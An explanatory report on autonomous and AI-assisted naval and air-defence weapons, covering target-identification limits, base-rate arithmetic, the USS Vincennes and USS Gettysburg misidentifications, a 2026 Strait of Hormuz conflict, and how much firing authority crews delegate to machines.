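# Autonomous weapons at sea and in the air and the risk of wrongful engagement and escalation

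## Autonomous and AI-assisted weapons at sea and in the air

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Navies have had such weapons since about 1980, mostly guns and missiles that protect ships from other missiles. Armed forces have since added drones, uncrewed boats and submarines, and software that picks out targets for people to attack. They use all of these in waters and airspace shared with other countries' forces, merchant ships and airliners. One danger is wrongful engagement, an attack that would not have happened if the attacker had identified the target correctly. The other is escalation, because an attack can widen a conflict even if it hits the right target.

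Crews often have very little time to avoid either. In early 2024 the Houthis, a militia that controls about a third of Yemen, were firing missiles and drones at merchant ships around the Bab-el-Mandeb, a strait 20 miles wide at the southern end of the Red Sea. American destroyers were there to shoot them down while smaller cargo lines kept sailing through. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that February that his crew could see an incoming ballistic missile one to two minutes out, and that he then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Such a missile flies at about 3,000 miles an hour, so it covers more than 12 miles in 15 seconds.

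A ballistic missile is easier to distinguish from civilian traffic than a slow drone or a small boat, because no airliner or fishing boat moves like one. Slow drones and small boats do give the crew more time to decide. Crews also have to make these decisions repeatedly over long periods. Task & Purpose, a military news site, describes a ten-hour Houthi attack that included twelve one-way attack drones and two cruise missiles.

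### The engagement sequence

What happens in those minutes follows a fixed order, the engagement sequence: detection, tracking, identification, decision, firing and a check of the result.

Detection starts with a radar echo, a sound, a radio emission or a camera image, and software has long filtered out waves, rain and birds. The ship's combat system then joins successive detections of an object into a track, which records its position, course, speed and presumed identity. To identify the object, a computer can compare its speed and height with known patterns, pick up the signals that merchant ships and airliners broadcast about themselves, and send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic challenge to which friendly craft return a coded reply. A reply can confirm that a craft is friendly, but one that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile.

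At the decision step, the computer can rank the tracks by danger and recommend a weapon, or order the shot itself if the crew has set it to. Computers have aimed and guided missiles for as long as guided missiles have existed. Checking the result is fairly simple when the target was a missile that has vanished from radar, but much harder when it was a boat that has only stopped.

A machine can carry out every step of an engagement, as it does in Phalanx, a very common radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Weapons differ in the points at which a person must act for this sequence to continue, or can act to stop it.

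### The person's place in the sequence

A weapon with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each attack, while one with a human on the loop attacks unless a person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds "human out of the loop" for weapons that nobody supervises once they are active, and notes that states have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The most often cited definitions are American and come from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon with a person on the loop therefore still counts as autonomous, because it can select and engage targets without further input.

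The directive's other large category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels is a specific target group, but a type of vessel is not, because when an operator sends a missile to find boats of a certain class, the missile selects the targets.

Homing missiles that lock on only after launch are close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous provided that crews use tactics that maximize the likelihood that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on. That is a fair assumption on an empty ocean, but it may fail in a strait full of tankers and fishing boats, and the seeker then selects the target even though the missile is classed as semi-autonomous.

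Decision-support systems are a separate category of software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the order to attack to a person. Whether such software should count as part of an autonomous weapon is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, is among those who want the American terms updated. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House ordered an update within 90 days.

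All of this is subject to the rules of engagement, a government's or commander's orders on when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. On 23 April 2026, for example, President Trump ordered the US Navy to destroy any Iranian boat laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz. A person or machine still has to establish that a boat is Iranian and that it is laying mines. Crews can turn parts of such an order into machine settings, such as an area, a speed or a direction of approach, but "laying mines" is much harder to write as a setting.

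### What fielded systems delegate

Crews delegate the most to close-in guns, which cover the smallest area. Once a crew switches Phalanx to automatic, the gun fires at whatever fits its criteria. The day before the CBS crew visited the Mason, another destroyer about 100 miles away used its close-in gun on a Houthi cruise missile that was a mile out. At a typical speed for such missiles, that leaves around six seconds before impact. The technology is decades old; the Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* dates the gun's operational trials to 1977, aboard USS Bigelow, and the start of production to 1978.

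Aegis, the combat system of American destroyers, and Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based air-defence system, both date from the 1980s and do similar work with missiles at much longer range. Their operators normally approve each launch, but both systems also have automatic modes. In these modes, the crew sets conditions in advance and the system fires at any track that meets them unless somebody intervenes. Like the original Phalanx, these modes use rules written by engineers rather than machine learning. When one of them shoots at the wrong aircraft, the incident is therefore evidence about automation and the people around it, not about modern AI.

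Loitering munitions circle over an area until they have a target and then dive on it. The operator's role depends on the model. The operator of an American Switchblade watches through the weapon's camera and picks the target. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for radar signals and attacks the source without further approval, so it fits the definition of an autonomous weapon better than many newer drones.

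Common one-way attack drones, such as Iran's Shahed, have very little autonomy, since they fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. In the same war, a single strike with a small remotely piloted drone takes three to six people: a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, a payload engineer and a commander who decides whether to strike.

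It is hard to determine how far drones have gone beyond this. CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that plans, navigates, identifies and strikes entirely by itself, and considers Russia's V2U the closest. Elsewhere, the same paper describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements can hardly both be right unless the paper uses "fully autonomous" in two senses. Nobody disputes that drones in Ukraine routinely use narrower functions such as automatic target recognition and navigation aids.

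The same uncertainty applies to uncrewed boats. On 12 July 2026 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed its first combat use of one-way attack sea drones, against Iran. Siegel, in *CENTCOM Debuts One-Way Attack Sea Drone Against Iranian Targets*, calls this an autonomous strike capability, but the military did not disclose which craft it used, and remote operators may have steered them all the way to their targets.

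Unlike the close-in gun, AI targeting software searches for targets across a whole theatre of war but leaves the firing to people. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence for targeting and which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. CSIS predicts that such software, which can already assign targets, will soon do so with no operator in the loop, and argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should therefore cover it. As long as a person selects each target, however, the software is decision support.

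### How sea and air differ from land

Forces at sea and in the air seldom have a front line to show them roughly who is where, as soldiers on land do. Warships of any state may sail the high seas, and rivals routinely watch each other there at close range. Maritime borders exist in law but are not marked on the water. The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is only 21 miles wide at its narrowest, with shipping lanes two miles wide in each direction, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Crisis*. Because a coastal state may claim 12 nautical miles of territorial sea, the two countries' waters meet in the middle, and every ship that passes through the narrows is in one or the other.

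Civilian ships use the same lanes as warships. Gungor (2026) reported in *US directs ships to transit Strait of Hormuz through Oman's territorial waters* that in May 2026, with the usual channel mined, the US Navy told merchant ships to go through Oman's waters while its own destroyers were passing through the strait. Attackers also hide among civilian boats. *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, an AVDD newsletter that digests press coverage, relays a Reuters report that attackers near the Omani port of Khasab hide among smugglers' boats, then fire on merchant ships or attach explosives to their hulls.

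Sensors reach much further at sea and in the air than on land, which both helps and misleads crews. A radar can detect an aircraft a hundred miles away, long before anyone can see it, but at that distance it gives only a position and a speed, and crews have to infer the rest.

However, the sea arguably suits automatic weapons better than a city does, because it has fewer people and objects, and a missile skimming the waves towards a ship has no innocent explanation. This is much of the reason automatic defences appeared on ships first. The argument holds for fast missiles on the open ocean, but it weakens as the water narrows and the contacts get slower.

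Uncrewed craft are even harder to identify. A boat without a crew may not answer a radio call, and it has no one on deck to react to a warning shot. Eric Lob, a political scientist quoted in Newsweek's *Iran's Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly*, argues that uncrewed boats let Iran lay mines and attack ships with less risk of retaliation against its own personnel. An uncrewed boat may still have people aboard, however. In 2026 the US military used an uncrewed vessel to help rescue the two-person crew of an Apache helicopter that had come down near the strait.

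### Three kinds of escalation

Accidental escalation occurs when an act that nobody in authority intended widens a conflict. For example, a ship's automatic gun might fire on a neighbour's patrol aircraft, leading the neighbour to retaliate. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts intentionally but does not expect the other to see the act as escalation. A navy might sink an uncrewed survey boat, thinking of it as equipment, and the owner might respond as if it had lost a warship. In deliberate escalation, one side chooses to intensify the conflict. In August 2026, American forces struck two launchers on Iran's Larak Island that were about to fire mines into the strait, and within hours Iran fired ballistic missiles at a US airbase in Jordan, according to Business Today's *West Asia tensions*.

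These categories depend on intent, which the other side usually has to guess quickly. Automation adds the possibility that no one ordered the shot.

### The 2026 war and the Strait of Hormuz

Many of the recent cases come from the conflict that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and American bases in the region, and declared the Strait of Hormuz closed to hostile shipping. The strait had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. *Timeline* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, covers events to the end of August.

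A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April, and the United States later extended it. When talks failed, the United States imposed a naval blockade on 13 April. It covered only traffic to and from Iranian ports but applied to ships of every flag. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Announces U.S. Blockade of the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) pointed out that boarding a neutral ship against resistance violates the sovereignty of its flag state. By early May hundreds of merchant ships were stuck in the Gulf. Their crews had watched intercepted drones and missiles explode over the water, according to CityNews' *U.S. denies Iran struck a military vessel* (2026). The United States then began guiding ships out, in an operation it said might involve more than 100 aircraft and 15,000 personnel, but soon suspended it.

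The two governments signed a memorandum on 18 June that was meant to lead to a final agreement. A week later, a drone hit a merchant ship in the strait. The United States blamed Iran and bombed it the next day. Iran fired on US bases in Kuwait and Bahrain two days after that. On 8 July, the United States struck 80 targets, Iran attacked 85 American military sites, and Trump declared the ceasefire over. The blockade resumed that month, and the deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August.

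Two Iranian navies have taken part. The regular navy has lost most of its surface fleet. The naval arm of the Revolutionary Guard is responsible for the Gulf and the strait, and relies on small boats, drones, coastal missiles and mines. In *Hormuz and the Era of Assymetry*, Vianello and Giorguli estimate that Iran has between 2,000 and 6,000 mines, and think it has laid only a few. A mine explodes without anyone deciding at that moment to detonate it, but the American directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines.

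As of early December 2026, the two sides have neither reached a settlement nor returned to full-scale war. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported on 4 December that Iran insists on seven conditions before it will reopen the strait and that American forces have turned back 163 vessels. Counts of the ships attacked in and around the strait since the start of November range from 17 to 28. Iran announces mine strikes on tankers almost daily, mostly without evidence. On 29 November, American aircraft destroyed an Iranian uncrewed boat that was trying to lay mines. The Times of Israel's *US destroys Iranian sea drone attempting to lay mines* (2026) reports that they destroyed another on 3 December.

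Even the amount of traffic is uncertain. Central Command says that more than 4,000 merchant ships have crossed under American protection "in recent months". IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* cites a tracking service that counted 5.4 crossings a day in the last week of November, compared with 84.8 before the crisis. The service counts only ships that broadcast their identity. At 5.4 crossings a day, 4,000 would take two years. Either traffic has collapsed very recently or most ships now cross with their transponders off, in which case a warship's radar shows them as contacts without names.

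## Identifying what a radar contact is

An American warship's crew labels every radar contact, even one it cannot identify, as friendly, hostile, unknown or something in between. Everyone in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights, then works from that label. The crew and the combat system choose the label by combining several clues. None of these clues reveals intent, and most are less reliable than they seem.

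The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives a very full public account of the weaknesses in the clues used to identify a radar contact. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz. The equipment has changed a good deal since then, but the weaknesses are mostly the same.

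### What each clue can prove

A ship sends its IFF query in several modes. In 1988, Modes I, II and IV were for military aircraft, and airliners answered in Mode III. Military aircraft can also answer in Mode III, so a reply in that mode is very weak evidence that an aircraft is civilian. Observers in the Gulf had seen Iranian military aircraft reply in Modes I, II and III, sometimes while flying along commercial routes. On 18 April 1988, during a day of fighting with the US Navy, Iranian F-4 fighters did not reply in any mode. An encrypted military reply, such as today's Mode 5, comes closest to proof that an aircraft is friendly because an enemy cannot easily imitate it, but no airliner can send one.

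Data links also help ships identify friendly aircraft. On Link 16, the network that American ships and aircraft now use, each aircraft reports its own position, and a ship that can match the report to a radar track knows that the track is a friend. The link also passes tracks between ships, so one crew's mistaken label can appear on another crew's screen. When IFF or a data link breaks down, friendly aircraft stay on the radar but show up as unknowns.

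Radar gives the speed and height of every aircraft it can track. Speed often doesn't distinguish an airliner from a fighter. An Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots, and Iranian F-14 fighters patrolled at 350 to 400. The radar operators on the Vincennes also couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. Height is more useful. Fogarty wrote that crews were unlikely to treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat. But an airliner flies low just after takeoff, and it stays low on a short flight across the Gulf.

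Flying in a commercial air corridor is weak evidence that an aircraft is civilian. Eighteen commercial routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, so a hostile aircraft could easily be in one by chance, and Iraqi warplanes deliberately followed the routes on their way to attack ships. Timetables help only when flights leave on time, and Fogarty doubted that any single ship could keep an accurate list of the more than 1,000 commercial flights a week in the Gulf.

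Crews can also call an unknown aircraft on the civilian and military distress frequencies. A reply may help identify it, but silence doesn't, because an airline pilot who is busy climbing away from an airport may not be listening, and one who is listening may not realise that he is the "unknown aircraft" on a certain course and speed. Obeying a warning can also be dangerous. On 8 June 1988 the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly hit another airliner. Fogarty recommended reading out the aircraft's IFF code in each warning, because the pilot has set that code himself and would recognise it.

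A warship's crew also listens for an aircraft's radar, which can reveal the aircraft's type. But fighters can fly with their radars off, and on the day of the shooting none of the three American ships nearby detected the airliner's weather radar. The crew can also point a fire-control radar at the aircraft and see whether it turns away. A military pilot may have a receiver that warns him of this, but an airline pilot normally doesn't, so a harmless airliner is likely to keep coming.

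The remaining method is visual identification, which Fogarty called the only positive means of distinguishing friendly or commercial aircraft from potentially hostile ones. It requires a fighter close enough to go and look, and the United States did not have enough fighters to keep a constant watch over the Gulf. Lookouts on the ship could not take their place, because visibility that morning was eight to ten miles and Iran's Maverick missiles could hit a ship from 13 miles away.

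### How the share of hostile contacts changes the meaning of an alarm

The value of a clue depends on how much more often it occurs with hostile aircraft than with harmless ones. An unanswered radio call is common with both, so it should barely change a crew's estimate of whether an aircraft is hostile. Even an excellent clue can mislead a crew that ignores how rare attackers are.

Suppose a classifier flags 99% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a tense peace, perhaps 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so a flag is correct 99 times out of 1,098, or about 9% of the time. In a war where 1 contact in 10 is hostile, the same classifier flags 9,900 hostile contacts and 900 harmless ones out of 100,000, so a flag is correct about 92% of the time.

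The general formula, with p for the share of contacts that are hostile, is:

Chance that a flag is right = 0.99p ÷ (0.99p + 0.01(1 − p))

A flag multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by 99, so starting odds of 1 to 9 become 11 to 1, and starting odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 10.

This is why a system tuned for war is dangerous in a tense peace. The software is as accurate as before and the crew trusts it just as much, but about ten of every eleven alarms are now false. Firing on every alarm would make sense only to someone who considers a missed attack more than ten times as bad as a wrongful engagement.

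The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, so that the classifier flags a contact only on stronger evidence. A stricter setting might wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless contacts but catch only 90% of hostile ones. These figures are also invented, but any real classifier involves this kind of trade-off.

| Per 100,000 contacts | Hostile, flagged | Hostile, missed | Harmless, flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
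|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense peace, loose setting | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Tense peace, strict setting | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| War, loose setting | 9,900 | 100 | 900 | 92% |
| War, strict setting | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 99% |

Compared with the looser setting, the strict one flags about 900 fewer harmless contacts in peacetime but misses nine more attackers. In war, it flags 810 fewer harmless contacts but misses 900 more attackers, any one of which might sink a ship. No setting is right for both, so a crew has to know whether it is in peace or war before it can choose. Even with the strict setting, about half the contacts flagged in peacetime are harmless, so a peacetime flag is a reason to send a fighter to look, if one is available.

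Shortly before the Vincennes case, a US Navy ship failed to recognise an attack in time. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired on the frigate USS Stark by mistake, killing 37 sailors. Commanders then received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. This moved the Navy towards the loose setting in the table.

An average error rate also doesn't show which contacts are misidentified. In the month before the Vincennes incident, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, and only two went to airliners, although thousands of commercial flights had crossed the area. Identifying the traffic was evidently easy most of the time. Fogarty noted that high-flying airliners that stayed far from Iran were relatively simple to identify. An airliner at low altitude, climbing out of an Iranian military airfield, was much harder to identify, and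 a classifier that is 99% accurate overall could be much less accurate on such contacts.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Aegis combat system on the Vincennes recorded its data on every track to tape, so investigators could compare that data with what the crew had believed.

That morning the ship was fighting small Iranian gunboats. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas four minutes after the ship opened fire, 27 minutes late. Iran's air force used the same airfield and had just moved F-14s there. The Airbus was a little over three miles from the centreline of its assigned corridor but still inside it, and the corridor passed over the gunfight. The plane climbed steadily and answered IFF queries in Mode III, with the code 6760, from takeoff until the missiles hit, all of which Aegis recorded correctly.

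About three minutes into the flight, however, the sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II reply, code 1100, on a separate IFF console. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s. If the reply had come from this aircraft, it would have been strong evidence, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II. But the console picked up replies only from the location its operator had selected, and that location did not move with the track. He had selected the aircraft as it left the runway and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the console was still receiving replies from the airfield after the airliner had flown on. Atmospheric layers were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. Aegis itself never attached a Mode II reply to the track.

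The report of an F-14 spread over the ship's internal voice circuits, and another sailor labeled the aircraft an F-14 on the large display. One officer saw it slowly climbing and called out that it might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to show he had heard. The crew kept sending warnings but got no answer. Rogers had intended to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had picked up no fighter radar.

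By this time one of the ship's two main guns had jammed. An officer threw the ship into a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks. When the airliner was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer following its track, began to report that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, eventually shouting. The aircraft was actually above 11,000 feet and climbing, as his own console showed. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had the same data but passed the report on without checking it. The large displays Rogers was using could not show altitude. Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people aboard.

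Several crew members later remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet. It did pass through that height, but only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. Navy medical specialists attributed the false reports to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator was convinced he was watching an F-14 attack, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had misread his console and called out the range, which was falling, as the altitude.

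The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Two of its sailors recalled reading a civilian code and taking the aircraft for a regular flight carrying pilgrims. The captain judged the aircraft no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. His decision was easier, because the airliner was going to pass his ship but was flying straight at the Vincennes.

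The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report had been decisive. He also thought the F-14 label had not been decisive, because without it the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never received the clear evidence he needed that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight.

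If Crowe was right, the airliner was in serious danger even if the ship's crew read every screen perfectly, because they needed proof that it was harmless and hardly any of the available clues could provide it. A fighter could also send a civilian code or use the air corridor, so neither counted for much. The airliner was too low for its altitude to rule out a fighter, and nobody was there to identify it by sight. A radio reply was about the only thing that might have helped.

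Whether it was reasonable to assume that the aircraft was hostile depends on which flights it is compared with. Iran's air force had last made a confirmed attack on shipping in February, and tens of thousands of commercial flights had crossed the Gulf since. Among all that traffic, far fewer than 1 in 1,000 aircraft were attackers. But this aircraft had left a military airfield during a gunfight and was heading for Rogers's ship, and in April Iranian fighters had come out during a sea battle. The hostile share among such aircraft must have been higher, though there had been too few cases to estimate it. Against that, airlines had scheduled ten departures from Bandar Abbas for that Sunday.

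Fogarty found no negligence and concluded that the crew had not knowingly fired on an airliner, which Iran did not believe. He led an American military inquiry into an American ship, and he had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor its wreckage. The strongest part of the inquiry is its comparison of the tapes with the crew's testimony, because it counts against the crew and because testimony from the Sides supports the tapes in showing that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

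### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

In the Red Sea case, the crew's equipment had faults. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Early on 22 December 2024, it fired on two American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The US Navy released a heavily redacted report of its investigation in December 2025.

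The Gettysburg had been having trouble identifying friendly aircraft for weeks. *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, from the military news site TWZ, lists the intermittent IFF faults that investigators found: old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies didn't appear, and replies failed to match up with tracks from other sensors. Link 16 was also unreliable. Air Force Times reported that it was down for about three hours on the evening of the shooting and came back a little over two hours before the ship fired. Then a helicopter had to land on the ship, so the crew reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but it was having radar trouble too.

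The crew was badly placed to notice any of this. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the lack of a refuelling ship had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's air strikes on the Houthis, and many in its combat information centre did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The watch also changed while the jets were returning. The sailors on duty when the ship fired did not know that the IFF was failing, according to TWZ.

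TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official who said that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that more drones were reported in the air. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. This belief probably did as much harm as the faulty IFF. Most aircraft approaching a carrier that is recovering its jets are friendly, but once the crew thought the last one had landed, they had to conclude that anything still flying towards the ships was not. The Super Hornets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

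The first missile destroyed a jet serving as a tanker, just after its two crew members had ejected. About a minute later, the crew of the second jet watched another missile turn towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Somebody had already called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reported.

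Investigators placed most of the blame on the Gettysburg's captain, whom the Navy had relieved in January 2025. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that nobody on the cruiser challenged the captain's reading of the situation firmly enough. The summary does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures had contributed, although its own account includes the IFF malfunction.

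The Navy's response suggests that human error was not the only cause. TWZ reported that one Navy officer said the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet, and another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the Gettysburg was the first ship of its class to go through a deep modernisation, which included its air-defence systems, so it was not a neglected old ship.

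### Would a machine have done better?

In both cases a person decided to fire, so neither is an example of an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target. Some people still cite such cases in favor of automation, arguing that people misread good data and a machine would have avoided the error. Others cite them against it, arguing that a machine working from the same faulty data would have fired sooner.

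The Vincennes case supports the first reading better than its critics usually admit. The US Department of Defense inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in his combat system, which showed the aircraft climbing and attached only the civilian code to it. The automatic part of the IFF equipment also kept the stray military reply away from the track, while the console that an operator had to adjust by hand picked it up. Fogarty therefore recommended looking at making that console follow the selected track automatically, and at adding an option to show altitude on the large displays.

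But a correct track does not identify the aircraft. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. Someone would still have had to write an autonomous system's rule for firing. A rule to spare any climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved Flight 655, but it would also have given every attacker a simple disguise. Rogers's superiors would not have accepted it, given how little weight Crowe put on either the climb or the code. A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles and ignored the ship's warnings would have killed the same 290 people, even if the crew had read every screen correctly. The case shows that a machine would not have mistaken the climb for a descent, but whether it would have held its fire depends on the threshold people set.

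The Gettysburg fits the second reading. An automatic mode on that ship would have started with the same two tracks, which were heading towards the carrier during a missile attack and gave no dependable reply identifying them as friendly. Under wartime settings it might well have fired at them, and perhaps at the third jet too, without a pause for anyone to question the identification. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that the equipment faults meant the ship was not tracking aircraft properly and might misidentify them. Patriot batteries made a similar error in 2003, when they mistook allied aircraft for missiles.

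Investigators, however, found that enough information existed to prevent the shooting. The cruiser's software could not access some of it, such as the flight plan and what people on the carrier knew about which jets were still in the air. Unlike a closed system, the cruiser's crew could have asked those people, but it didn't. Investigators also faulted the sailors for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it makes a person in the loop a much weaker safeguard against faulty data.

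The second reading also assumes that the machine is fairly crude. Engineers could write software that treats a sudden loss of friendly replies as a sign of a broken receiver. Nobody on the Gettysburg's watch made that inference, because nobody had told them that the IFF was failing. However, such a rule would have the same drawback as any stricter threshold. An enemy may also jam friendly replies just before a raid, and a ship that holds its fire whenever its IFF looks faulty would hold its fire then too.

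## Deciding how much to leave to the machine when seconds count

A crew under attack may not have time to question an identification, so commanders decide beforehand how much the machine may do on its own. They have roughly three options. In manual defence, a person is "in the loop" and must approve each shot. In supervised automatic defence, the machine fires on its own while a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it. In unsupervised automatic defence, nobody is watching closely enough to stop it, or the engagement ends too soon for anyone to try, which means a supervised system can become unsupervised without anyone changing a setting.

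### The time budget

The curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is fairly close. With both heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which it comes into view is about:

Radar horizon = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

The inputs in this example are illustrative. If a ship's radar is 16 metres above the water and an incoming missile is 4 metres above it, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√16 + √4), or 24.7 km. If the ship must stop the missile by the time it is 5 km away, the missile is in view for 19.7 km before that point. At 280 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it covers that distance in 70 seconds. If the equipment needs 25 of those seconds to form a track, aim, launch and reach the missile, the crew has about 45 seconds to identify it and decide. At 700 metres a second, the missile covers the same distance in 28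 seconds, and the crew has about 3.

| Illustrative case | Crew's time, missile at 280 m/s | Crew's time, missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Radar at 16 m, equipment needs 25 s | 45 s | 3 s |
| Radar at 16 m, equipment needs 15 s | 55 s | 13 s |
| Radar at 25 m, equipment needs 25 s | 60 s | 9 s |
| Radar aircraft overhead at 3,000 m, equipment needs 25 s | 13 min | 5 min |

In 45 seconds, an officer can look at a missile's course and speed, check the IFF and ask a colleague, but nobody can do all that in three seconds. Even 45 seconds may be too short if several missiles appear together. If each check takes ten seconds, a single officer can check four missiles in that time but not a fifth.

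The table also shows that the time available depends partly on what other equipment the navy has deployed. A radar aircraft can in theory increase the warning time from seconds to minutes, but the horizon is an upper limit, and the radar may not detect a small missile that far away. Even with only the ship's own radar, the crew would have about six minutes to respond to a propeller drone flying at 50 metres a second. Lack of time can therefore hardly justify automatic fire against one such drone, though the argument is stronger against thirty.

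### What each mode offers

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with an operator on the loop. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, much of that time for the Army, describes both in *Patriot Wars*. Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence how the system conducts the engagement.

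This is partly an accident of history. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would have been a minor problem. Patriot works much lower down, among aircraft of every kind. The Army at first advised crews not to use automatic mode at all. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles come in too fast for a person to manage each step.

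Aegis allows finer settings because its operators write their own conditions for automatic action, called "doctrine statements". Crews also have graded states of readiness. An older Navy training slide, FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, describes a posture in which the firing devices are installed and the commander may allow automatic engagement, but operators must still take a further action before a weapon can fire. At the other extreme, a crew can set the Phalanx gun to fire two seconds after it detects a target, according to a June 1996 report in The Virginian-Pilot, a Norfolk newspaper.

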